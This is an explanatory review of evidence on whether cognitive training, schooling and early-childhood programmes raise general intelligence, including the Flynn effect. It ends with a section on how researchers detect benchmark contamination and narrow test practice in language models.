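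Thompson, Waskom and colleagues (2013) found a similar result in *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, using a different active control. Twenty people trained on dual n-back for about 40 minutes a day over four weeks, more than anyone had done in the 2008 study. Another 19 practiced tracking several moving objects at once, and 19 did not train. The tracking group more than doubled the speed at which it could follow the objects. The dual n-back group's accuracy score rose from 1.09 to 2.60, while the untrained group's rose only from 1.15 to 1.41. On Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, however, the dual n-back group solved an average of 13.3 of 17 puzzles before training and 13.2 after.

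Before the training, scores on dual n-back and Raven's correlated at 0.50, but people who became much better at dual n-back did not become better at Raven's. Van der Maas and colleagues had warned that this might happen.

### Why one reasoning test is not enough

Even with perfect controls, a gain on one matrix test could come from a skill that helps only on that test, a concern Hayes and colleagues also had about memory training. Redick and colleagues therefore measured fluid intelligence with eight tests, including analogies, number series and imagining how a folded sheet of paper would look when opened. They also tested vocabulary, general knowledge, perceptual speed and multitasking.

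The tests' g loadings also differed widely, from 0.71 for the standard version of Raven's to 0.16 and 0.21 for two speed tests in which people compared strings of numbers or letters. A rise of half a standard deviation in g should therefore have raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations on Raven's and only 0.11 on the letter test, but the trained group did not show this pattern.

A single result among many tests can also arise by chance. In Thompson and colleagues' trial, the object-tracking group gained more than the other trained group on one of the other reasoning tests. Nobody had predicted this, and with more than a dozen comparisons, an occasional difference like this is not surprising.

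### What the pooled studies show

Each of these trials was too small to rule out a slight benefit. With about 20 people in a group, a real gain of 0.2 standard deviations could easily go unnoticed. Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, can estimate smaller effects.

*Is Working Memory Training Effective?* (Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, 2013) combined 23 studies of children and adults and found gains of 0.79 standard deviations on verbal working memory tasks and 0.52 on spatial ones. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) analyzed 87 publications, and the benefit shrank as the tests became less like the training. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* gives their estimates as about 0.8 on the trained tasks, 0.3 on other memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests of far transfer.

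The table gives the estimates for nonverbal ability, which studies usually measured with matrix puzzles and similar tests. The 2016 figures come from *Working memory training in healthy young adults*.

| Analysis | Passive controls | Active controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, all ages | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 2016, adults | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2016, adults, n-back training only | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The two adult estimates with active controls, 0.10 and 0.15, were statistically significant and equivalent to about 1.5 and 2 IQ points. But *Working memory training in healthy young adults* found that, among the studies behind these estimates, the five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and only one measure of nonverbal ability. In four of these five, the control group's scores had fallen by more than the trained group's had risen. Most of the apparent benefit in those four studies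 therefore came from an unexplained decline in the control group, which is hard to attribute to the training.

Results for children are similar. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* found a gain of 0.46 on memory tasks and 0.12 on far transfer, with smaller effects in the better-designed studies. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues analysed a larger collection of studies covering all ages. They again found a moderate improvement on memory tasks, and none on other abilities when the control groups were active.

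Training on one memory task does not always improve performance even on other memory tasks. The Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout* describes a meta-analysis in which n-back training greatly improved performance on other n-back tasks but had only small effects on other measures of working memory. In Redick and colleagues' trial, people who had trained on dual n-back did no better than the control groups on two memory tests of a different type, called complex span tasks. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, trained people on complex span tasks. Their participants improved on similar tasks with new materials, but not on fluid intelligence. Some of what researchers call a gain in working memory may therefore be a better method for one family of tasks, as it was for S.F.

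### Chess and music

Chess and music lessons last longer than most computer training and involve more varied skills. Chess players and musicians tend to score above average on cognitive tests. The lessons may raise their scores, but children who already score well may also be more likely to start lessons and persist with them. Experiments are needed to separate these explanations.

Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments on chess lessons and those on music lessons. In 2016 they found that chess lessons raised children's school and cognitive test results by about 0.34 standard deviations. However, almost none of the studies had compared chess with another new activity, so the gain could have come from the novelty or the extra attention. In 2020 they found that music lessons had an effect of about 0.2 in studies without random assignment or active controls, but close to zero in studies that had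 both.

### The defenders' replies

Jacky Au, Jaeggi and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training in 2015 and estimated a gain in fluid intelligence of 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. They also disputed the usual view that expectations explain why results differ between studies with active and passive controls. If expectations raise scores, active control groups should improve more on the reasoning tests than passive ones, but they found that both improved by similar amounts.

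Studies with passive controls may differ from studies with active controls in ways unrelated to expectations, so the gap between the columns in the table is not a reliable estimate of the placebo effect. But an active control task does not necessarily create the same expectations as working memory training. In Redick and colleagues' trial, the dual n-back group was more likely than the visual search group to believe that its memory and intelligence had improved. If only the trained group expects to become more intelligent, expectations could improve its scores even when active and passive control groups improve equally.

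Another reply is that the averages hide people who do benefit. *Enhancing Intelligence* argues for looking at individuals as well as groups. In a 2011 study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on fluid intelligence, but the half of the trained children who had improved most at the training task did better on reasoning tests than the other half. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance* describes another trial in which researchers divided the trained children the same way and found no transfer in either half.

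Comparing children by how much they improved in training is hard to interpret even when it shows a difference. Although the researchers assigned children to the training at random, those who improved most may have been more motivated, or better at learning in general, and might have gained more on a reasoning test whatever they had practised. The 2016 meta-analysis also found that studies with larger gains in working memory did not have larger gains in other abilities, as would be expected if better working memory caused better reasoning.

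*Training Working Memory for Two Years* tested whether more training would raise fluid intelligence. Participants trained for 40 hours over two years, several times as long as in the 2008 experiment. Their working memory improved substantially, but the gain in fluid intelligence, measured as a latent variable, was 0.08 standard deviations, which could easily have been due to chance. The changes on the separate fluid intelligence tests ranged from −0.12 to 0.11.

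At least in healthy young adults, the evidence is therefore strong that this type of training does not raise IQ by several points. The evidence against a gain of one or two points is weaker.

### Longer, broader or earlier training

Forty hours is much less than S.F. spent on digits alone, and far less than a child spends in school. Most of these experiments also trained a single kind of task. If a sixth of a lasting gain spreads to every other ability, as in the main simulation of mutualism, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in working memory would add only about 0.05 standard deviations to each of the others, too little for any of these trials to detect. Training many abilities at once might have a larger combined effect.

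Short training programmes give little support to the idea that younger children might respond differently because their abilities are still developing. Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka (2017), in *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory, with No Transfer Effects*, gave ten training sessions to children aged 8 to 10 and found gains in working memory but not in intelligence. Ten sessions cannot show what several years of training would do, and children younger than eight may respond differently.

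The people in the adult trials were not typical either. Those in Thompson and colleagues' trial had an average IQ of about 120, and training might do more for people who start with a lower IQ.

Nearly all these studies measured what people could do on a test soon after training. Few measured how quickly people then learned something new, although that is what general learning ability means. Researchers could measure this by teaching the trained and control groups an unfamiliar subject after training and comparing their progress. Without that comparison, a null result on Raven's is good evidence that reasoning scores did not rise, but only indirect evidence about learning.

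## Evidence from schooling, early-childhood programmes and rising scores across generations

The longest working memory trial gave people 40 hours of practice, while twelve years of school give a child about 12,000 hours of lessons in many subjects. If broad experience can raise general ability, schooling is an obvious place to look for the effect.

Researchers can't randomly keep children out of school, so they rely on natural experiments, in which similar children get different amounts of schooling because of a law or their date of birth. They have also tested intensive programmes for very young children and compared the scores of people born decades apart.

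### How much a year of school raises scores

People with more schooling do better on intelligence tests, but children who do well on the tests also tend to stay in school longer. In *How much does education improve intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) pooled 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants, all from studies designed to separate the effect of schooling on scores from the tendency of high scorers to stay in school.

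Some of these studies compared people who had similar test scores in childhood but then spent different lengths of time in education. On average, each extra year was associated with a later score about 1.2 IQ points higher. But childhood scores contain error. If two teenagers have the same score and only one goes to university, that one was probably already more able, and the test missed it. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* calls this a serious weakness and finds a smaller effect of higher education after allowing for measurement error.

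Changes in the school-leaving age give a cleaner comparison. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, but not everywhere at once, so boys of the same age faced different rules depending on where they lived. They took an ability test on entering military service, at about 19. To estimate the effect of one year of schooling, researchers divide the reform's effect on average scores by its effect on average years of schooling. For example, if a reform adds only 0.2 years to the average, because most pupils would have stayed on anyway, and raises the average score by 0.74 points, the estimated effect of a year is 3.7 points, which was the figure for Norway. The average across all studies of this kind was about 2.1 points. These estimates apply to pupils who would otherwise have left as early as possible, and others might gain more or less.

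The remaining studies used the cut-off date for starting school. A child born just before it enters a year earlier than one born just after it, although they are almost the same age. Within a school grade, older children score slightly higher, so researchers can plot each grade's scores against age, draw a line through them and extend it to the cut-off. If the line for one grade reaches 100 there and the line for the next grade starts at 105, the extra year of school added 5 points. A study of more than 12,000 Israeli children found gains on all 12 of its tests, and a year of school raised scores about twice as much as a year of age. Across studies using this design, the average gain from an extra year of school was 5.2 points.

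| What the studies compare | Gain per year (IQ points) | Average age at the later test |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar earlier scores | 1.2 | 63 |
| Pupils under different school-leaving ages | 2.1 | 48 |
| Children on either side of an entry cut-off | 5.2 | 10 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies tested people at different ages. The studies that found large gains tested children who were still at school, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed them to see whether the gains lasted. The other two designs give conflicting evidence on this. Among people with similar earlier scores, the estimated gain fell from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83, but in the studies of school-leaving ages it did not fall with age.

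The yearly figures also can't simply be added up. Twelve years at 5.2 points a year would add more than 60 points, enough to raise an average score to one that almost nobody reaches. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains accumulate.

It is reasonably certain, though, that schooling raises scores, because the three designs have different weaknesses and all found a gain. Corrections for unpublished results reduced the estimates only modestly, to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points. The size of the gain is much less certain. Individual studies have put it anywhere from 1 to 10.8 points a year, according to *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*.

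Some of the gain is knowledge of the material that schools teach. In the studies of entry cut-offs, a year of school added 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic and other school subjects. But it also added 3.8 points on the remaining tests, which covered abilities such as reasoning and mental speed. Schooling therefore improves performance beyond the subjects taught, while a few weeks of memory training apparently does not improve performance beyond the tasks practised.

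### Whether schooling raises g

Most of the pooled studies reported results for separate tests, so they could not show whether g had risen. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) investigated this in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, using data on 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in Scotland at age 11. At about 70 they took ten tests, including matrix puzzles, copying symbols and recalling a story.

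Ritchie and colleagues compared three models of how schooling could have affected these later scores, all of which adjusted for the score at age 11. In model A, schooling affects only g, so its effect on each test must be proportional to the test's g loading. In model B, schooling affects g and also affects particular tests directly. In model C, it affects particular tests but not g.

Each model implies a set of correlations between the ten tests, the childhood score and years of schooling. The further these are from the real correlations, the worse the model fits. A model with more adjustable effects will nearly always fit better, so the comparison adds a penalty of 2 for each effect.

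| Model | Effects of schooling | Mismatch | Mismatch plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: g only | 1 | 237.4 | 239.4 |
| B: g and particular tests | 3 | 224.2 | 230.2 |
| C: particular tests only | 7 | 206.3 | 220.3 |

Model C did best even after the penalty. The result held when Ritchie and colleagues changed several details of the analysis, and they concluded that schooling improves specific skills without improving g. An earlier study of the same people fits this conclusion. Those with more schooling had higher IQ scores but did not react faster.

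However, all three models fit the data well by the usual standards, and the differences between them were small. The skills in model C are also not very specific. Schooling affected seven of the ten tests, including those for reasoning, spatial construction, verbal memory and speed. The other three all required people to hold a short sequence in mind. What these Scots gained at school applied to a much wider range of tasks than what S.F. gained from his practice, which left him with a nearly ordinary memory for letters.

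If g is a single cause, saying that it did not rise means that schooling improved many of the abilities it affects without changing g itself. If g only summarises a person's abilities, the distinction between raising g and raising those abilities matters much less, because someone who improves at seven kinds of task out of ten has become more able in general, even if the gains don't match the tasks' loadings on g. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling might improve reasoning and memory scores through knowledge, which can give people better strategies and test-taking skills, and through years of mental stimulation, which might change the brain. Unlike test-taking skills, better strategies could be useful far beyond tests.

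The Scottish data have further limits. Almost 60 years passed between the two sets of tests, and an early gain in g could have faded in that time. The study also controlled for earlier ability with only one childhood test. Childhood scores correlated at 0.42 with years of schooling, which had a standard deviation of about 1.1 years. If the childhood test had a reliability of 0.9 and schooling had no effect, this kind of analysis would still show a gain of about 0.7 IQ points per year of school. Some of the apparent effect of schooling may therefore be earlier ability that the childhood test did not measure.

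Better schools may not have the same effect as more schooling. Ritchie and colleagues describe a study in which school quality affected children's results in mathematics and English but not their processing speed, working memory or reasoning.

### The Milwaukee Project

School begins at five or six, and by then it may be too late to change general ability much. The Milwaukee Project, which began in the 1960s, worked with children from within months of birth. It enrolled about 40 children of mothers with low IQs in a poor part of Milwaukee. Half attended a centre where staff taught and cared for them all day until they started school, and their mothers received job training and help running a home. The other half were a control group. Howard Garber published the full results in 1988.

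When the programme ended, the children who had attended the centre were about six and had an average IQ of 120, compared with 87 in the control group. No later programme has matched this 33-point gap. By age ten the averages were 105 and 85. At 14 the gap was ten points, and the children from the programme were doing no better at school than the control group. Both groups had school results typical of children with an IQ of about 80.

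Arthur Jensen argued in 1989 that the project had raised IQ without raising g. The staff had spent years on activities resembling the contents of intelligence tests, and he thought the children had learned to do well specifically on such tests. If their g had risen, he reasoned, they should also have learned more at school. He used school learning to judge whether the gains transferred. Learning arithmetic and reading from ordinary lessons is much closer to what people mean by general learning ability than answering a tester's questions is.

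School results are a reasonable check, but this study was too small for them to be decisive. If the ten-point IQ gap at age 14 was a real difference in ability, and IQ and school results correlate at about 0.6, the groups' school results should have differed by the equivalent of about 6 IQ points. A study with fewer than 20 children in each group would miss a difference of that size more often than not. The untrained control group also did slightly worse at school than its IQ predicted, so poor schools or difficult homes may have held both groups back.

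IQ compares children with others of the same age, so a child's IQ can fall without the child forgetting anything. The older formula for IQ is mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Under this formula, a six-year-old with an IQ of 120 has a mental age of 7.2, which means the child performs like a typical child of that age.

| Group | Mental age at 6 | Mental age at 10 | Growth in four years |
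|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | 7.2 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| Control | 5.2 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

On this rough calculation, the children from the programme kept their two-year lead, but after it ended they learned no faster than the control group. The same lead was worth fewer IQ points only because the children were older. This is what one would expect if the programme had taught them a great deal without improving their ability to learn. Modern tests calculate IQ differently, and a year of mental age may not mean the same thing at six and at ten, so the close match between the groups' later rates of learning may be less exact than it looks.

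The project's reputation has also suffered because its first director, Rick Heber, went to prison for misusing public funds. Larger trials give better evidence of what early programmes can do.

### Why early gains fade

UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* describes a meta-analysis in which the psychologist John Protzko pooled about 40 randomised trials with 7,584 young children. The programmes raised IQ, but the gains shrank after the programmes ended. Protzko found that this happened because the trained children lost their advantage, rather than because the control groups caught up once they started school. The control groups' scores stayed the same.

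Protzko thought this was evidence against theories in which abilities and environments reinforce each other. Under these theories, a child who becomes more able should seek out harder books and cleverer friends, and so keep the gain or even add to it. He suggested that intelligence adapts to current demands and declines when those demands decrease.

The result is less of a problem for mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other grow. In the model van der Maas and colleagues proposed, a gain disappears unless the programme also raises the limits on a child's abilities.

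Jensen argued that the gains fade because they were never gains in g. Protzko tested this in 2016 by re-analysing a randomised trial of 985 children, in which the programme ran from birth to age three. Neuroscience News' *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence* reports that he found the programme had raised g at age three. The tests met a strict standard of measurement invariance, so the improvement was not confined to a few of them. No effect remained at ages five and eight.

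This is the clearest evidence in this field that experience can raise g, and it also shows that the gain may not last. Jensen's distinction may still explain what happened in Milwaukee, but it can't explain fade-out in general. A constant lead in mental age can't explain this case either, because a lead that was clear at three would not disappear by five just because the children were older.

g at age three may not be the same thing as g in an adult. Scores in infancy barely correlate with adult scores, and even at two or three the correlation is only moderate. A programme could therefore raise the general factor in toddlers' tests without much effect on whatever produces the general factor later.

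### Adult outcomes after the test gains have gone

Some programmes seem to have improved people's lives even though their effect on IQ disappeared. The best-known is the Perry Preschool Project, which began in Michigan in 1962 with 123 poor children who had low test scores. About half attended preschool for a year or two and had weekly home visits from teachers, while the rest served as a control group. The preschool group's IQs rose well above the control group's, but the difference disappeared within a few years of the children starting school. Yet 65 per cent of the preschool group had graduated from a regular high school by age 40, compared with 45 per cent of the control group, and 36 per cent had been arrested five or more times, compared with 55 per cent.

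In North Carolina, the Abecedarian Project assigned 111 children from poor families either to full-time educational care from infancy to age five or to a control group without it. The effect on IQ shrank over time, but at 21 the treated group still scored about four points higher. About 36 per cent of the treated group had attended a four-year college by then, compared with 14 per cent of the control group.

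These are small studies of very disadvantaged children, and larger, cheaper public programmes have had more mixed results. But the two studies used random assignment and followed people for decades, so they deserve some weight. They show that a programme can have lasting benefits that an IQ test does not detect.

The programmes may have improved adult outcomes without raising general learning ability. A child who has learned to sit still, get on with teachers and finish a piece of work is more likely to graduate, even if they learn no faster. The Perry children may have gained something closer to the persistence of Hausknecht's police recruits than to g. Adult outcomes matter most to the people concerned, but they depend on too many things to be good evidence of which ability has changed.

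### Rising scores across generations

The largest change in test scores happened without any programme. Publishers of intelligence tests periodically give them to a new sample of people and reset the average to 100. During the twentieth century they had to keep raising the standard for an average score, because each new sample did better than the last on the old questions. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s.

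Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined 271 samples, with almost 4 million people from 31 countries, in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*. The gains between 1909 and 2013 varied with the kind of test:

| Kind of test | Gain per year (IQ points) | Gain over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 12.3 |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| Full IQ test | 0.28 | 8.4 |
| Crystallised | 0.21 | 6.3 |

Genes can't have changed enough in a few generations to produce the rise in test scores, so the causes must be mainly environmental. Possible causes include longer schooling, better nutrition and health, smaller families and more demanding jobs.

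The gains in test scores are too large to be entirely gains in intelligence. At 0.28 points a year, scores rise 28 points in a century, so an average person of 1909 would score 72 by the standards of 2009. A score that low would lead a psychologist today to check for an intellectual disability. But the average adult of 1909 held a job and raised a family, often in harder conditions than their great-grandchildren face. Flynn made a similar argument about young Dutch men, who gained about 20 points on a matrix test between 1952 and 1982. He pointed out that nobody had noticed a great increase in Dutch genius.

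Scores on fluid tests rose about twice as fast as scores on knowledge tests, which is also odd because fluid tests supposedly depend least on learning. If a change in culture can add 12 points to scores on matrix puzzles in 30 years, the puzzles depend on culture more than people had thought.

### Whether g rose

te Nijenhuis and van der Flier (2013), in *Is the Flynn effect on g?*, applied the method of correlated vectors, which checks whether the tests with the highest g loadings show the largest gains. Using 11 sets of results with 16,663 people in total, they found a correlation of −0.38. *The Flynn effect, group differences, and g loadings* (2013), which examined further American and Dutch data, also found a small negative correlation on average.

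These figures fit the view that the gains were mostly in specific skills, but they are much weaker than the corrected correlation of about −1 for people who simply retake a test. They also rest on only eleven sets of results from five papers. The method can miss a modest rise in g when larger gains in specific skills hide it, as with the invented battery of five subtests. A correlation of −0.38 is therefore compatible with some rise in g over the century.

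Stronger evidence comes from a 2004 study in which Wicherts and colleagues compared earlier and later generations in five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. Measurement invariance failed between generations, so a rise in the underlying ability can't fully explain the gains. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) cite the study as evidence that the Flynn effect does not involve g. The study doesn't show this, because the underlying ability may also have risen.

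A vocabulary question becomes easier when a rare word becomes common, and timed tests become easier for people who have learned at school to guess instead of leaving a blank. A psychologist who compares a grandmother's score from 1950 with her granddaughter's from 2000 is then comparing two different measurements, even if every question is the same.

### Learning the rules of the puzzles

To explain the pattern of the gains, Armstrong and Woodley also proposed that recent generations have become better at finding and using rules, and so score higher on the tests that depend most on them. A matrix test, for instance, contains dozens of puzzles but relies on a few rules. Each row may contain one circle, one square and one triangle, or the number of dots may increase by one from left to right. Someone who knows to look for such rules has much less to work out.

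This would explain why scores rose faster on matrix tests than on vocabulary tests, since a small set of rules can't supply the meanings of thousands of words. It also connects the Flynn effect with the gains from retaking a matrix test, which Hayes and colleagues traced partly to a change in how people looked at the puzzles. Generations that grew up with diagrams, timetables and computer menus may have some of the same advantage the first time they take a matrix test.

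Hardly anyone practises matrix puzzles in everyday life. If people became better at them through other experience, what they learned carried over to material they had never seen. That is transfer by the usual definition, and possibly quite far transfer. The rule-use account therefore does not reduce the Flynn effect to test practice, but it leaves open how widely the new skill applies.

### Flynn's account

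Flynn came to believe that the gains reflected real changes in how people think, but not a rise in general intelligence. He said that people in 1900 focused on the practical uses of things, while their descendants were accustomed to sorting the world into categories and reasoning about hypothetical cases.

One of James Flynn's examples was the question of what dogs and rabbits have in common. A modern child says that both are mammals. A child in 1900 would have been more likely to say that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is true and had more practical use then, but earns no marks. American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on the Wechsler subtest that asks such questions. They gained only about 3 points on average on general information, arithmetic and vocabulary.

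Flynn also drew on interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria conducted with peasants in Soviet Central Asia in the 1930s. Luria told them that there were no camels in Germany and that a certain city was in Germany, then asked whether the city had camels. Some replied that they had never been there, or that a large city probably had camels. They could reason well about things they knew, but they would not accept a premise from a stranger and reason from it.

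On Flynn's account, people learn a habit of thought, yet it helps them with a wide range of tasks, including science, law, computing and intelligence tests. It would have helped a farmer in 1900 much less. The habit is therefore neither g nor a trick for passing tests, and its effects resemble the broad gains from schooling that Ritchie and colleagues found in Scotland. Schooling is a likely source of the habit, since children in lessons constantly have to classify things and answer questions about hypothetical situations.

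His account fits the uneven gains well, but he formed it after seeing them. It would be more convincing if researchers could measure the habit separately and show that people who had more of it made larger gains. It is also unclear whether the habit helps people learn. A student who readily accepts abstract premises should find an algebra lesson easier to follow. If so, some of the Flynn effect would be a gain in learning ability, at least for the kind of learning that modern schools require.

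### Falling scores

Pietschnig and Voracek found that the rise has slowed in recent decades, and in some countries it has reversed. Norwegian conscripts' scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell among those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both the rise and the fall appear in comparisons between brothers. This rules out the explanations that less able parents were having more children or that immigration had changed the population, and suggests that the cause was again in people's surroundings.

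Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues reported in 2023 that scores had also fallen in the United States, based on results from an online test that about 394,000 adults took between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell on matrix puzzles, letter and number series, and verbal reasoning, but rose on a test of mentally rotating objects. The participants were volunteers rather than a random sample, and the mix of people taking the test could have changed over the years. Still, the uneven pattern looks more like a change in which skills people exercise than a general decline.

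People who doubt that the rise in scores reflects greater intelligence should be equally cautious about interpreting the fall. If a generation can gain points because school and work accustomed it to certain kinds of problem, a later one can lose them because it spends its time differently. The ability to learn may not have changed in either case.

### Separating the parts of a broad experience

Natural experiments can show the effects of training that is far longer and more varied than any laboratory could provide. The better training trials used an active control group to rule out the effect of expectations. Such a group is hardly necessary when participants, like the Norwegian teenagers affected by a change in the law, do not know they are part of an experiment and so are not trying to please a researcher.

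Researchers who study school reforms don't control what the training consists of. When Chase and Ericsson wanted to know how S.F. remembered so many digits, they could change the digits. A reform that adds a year of school adds mathematics, essay writing, examinations, discipline and a year's delay in starting work, all at once. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention three ways school might raise scores, from an earlier review by Stephen Ceci: it teaches some of the material in the tests, trains people in abstract thinking, and teaches them to concentrate and control themselves. The first would make a score less useful as a measure of general ability, while the other two might make people better at learning almost anything.

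Comparing scores on different tests can partly separate the possible causes of schooling's effect. Schooling also raises scores on tests of things that schools do not teach, so direct teaching of the material can't be the only cause. But better concentration and a higher g could each raise scores on every test, so a rise across the whole battery would not show which was responsible.

Comparing later outcomes might better distinguish general learning ability from trained test performance, but this evidence is also thin. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob cite a study in which raising the school-leaving age improved people's health and wellbeing as well as their IQ. They knew of no study that had tested whether the IQ gains caused the improvements in health and wellbeing.

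## Checks on whether language models were trained for the test

Developers of language models choose the training data but rarely publish it, so outsiders often have to infer from a model's answers how much it was trained for a benchmark.

A model's score can exceed its wider ability for three reasons. The training data may have contained the benchmark's questions or answers, which is called contamination. The model may have practised the same kind of problem without seeing the actual questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task. Or the developer may have tested many versions of the model and published only the best result. A student could similarly get hold of the exam paper, work through hundreds of past papers, or take the exam ten times and report only the highest mark.

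### Leaked questions and answers

The most direct check for contamination is to search the training data for the benchmark, but usually only the developer can do this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no published figures on how far their training data overlap with the tests.

Developers who do check look for copied or closely reworded questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This can catch a leaked question, but it would not flag new tasks of the same general kind as the benchmark's.

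Someone without access to the training data can try to make a model recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt with a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model has to change a project's code so that it passes hidden tests. The original programmers' fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

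OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting them. The recitations prove that some contamination occurred, but they do not show how much it raised any model's score.

The audit also found faults that lowered scores. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, and judged 59.4 per cent of them, about 82, seriously flawed. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. The benchmark has 500 problems, so a model that failed only the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

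OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

These figures imply that models were passing many broken tasks. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, which leaves 482 sound ones. A score of 80.3 per cent is about 587 passes, so at least 105 must have been on broken tasks. If only 200 tasks were broken, as OpenAI's other review found, the minimum is 56. Some broken tasks had weak tests that let incomplete fixes through, but the engineers judged this the main fault in only about 69. Where a model passed a task with a different main fault, it may have guessed an unstated requirement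 or seen the original fix, or the engineers may have been wrong to call the task broken.

### Fresh questions of the same kind

Researchers who write new questions don't need to see the training data. The best-known example involves GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year.

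For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a private test set of 1,205 new problems in the style of the GSM8k benchmark. People wrote all the problems without help from a language model.

The new problems had to be about as hard as the old ones for a drop in scores to be meaningful, so the researchers matched the two sets by the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People offered a reward for spotting the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

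Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests these models had partly memorised the benchmark. This tendency accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the drops, so other causes or chance probably mattered too.

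Contamination does not always inflate a score. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop on the new problems, and its developer is unlikely to have removed the leaked problems from the data for that model alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6 per cent, solved more than half of the new problems.

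These results are out of date, because they describe models available in the first half of 2024. The researchers promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, when they expected school mathematics to be too easy to distinguish new models. Leading models are now far beyond this level.

### Altered questions

Changing old questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the drop was negligible.

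A model's scores also varied between the 50 sets of altered questions, by more than 12 points in one case. Chance could produce this variation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread would be smaller if the model always solved some questions and always failed others, but it would not disappear.

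A further experiment added an irrelevant detail to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. One model's accuracy fell by more than 65 per cent on questions like this, and even o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, did significantly worse than it had without the added details.

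Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The subtraction does look like a habit learned from problems in which every number matters, and a pupil who had seen only such problems might make the same mistake. This mistake is evidence of narrow practice, but a model that reasons well in general can still get a particular kind of problem wrong. The results also date from 2024 and should not be applied to current models.

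### Practice that fresh questions cannot detect

Suppose a developer trains a model on half a million school mathematics problems, none of them from GSM8K. The model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k would both rise, so it would show no drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, even if the training did little to improve its other abilities.

GSM1k tests the same subject with new problems, much as 40 new words would test the vocabulary of Koretz's applicants. It can show whether a model's skill extends to school math problems the model has not seen, but not whether it extends to other kinds of problem.

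In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) found that models ranked in much the same order on GSM8K and on a set of altered GSM8K questions, but in a very different order on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. A model that has practised one style of question keeps its advantage when only the details change, but may lose it when the style changes.

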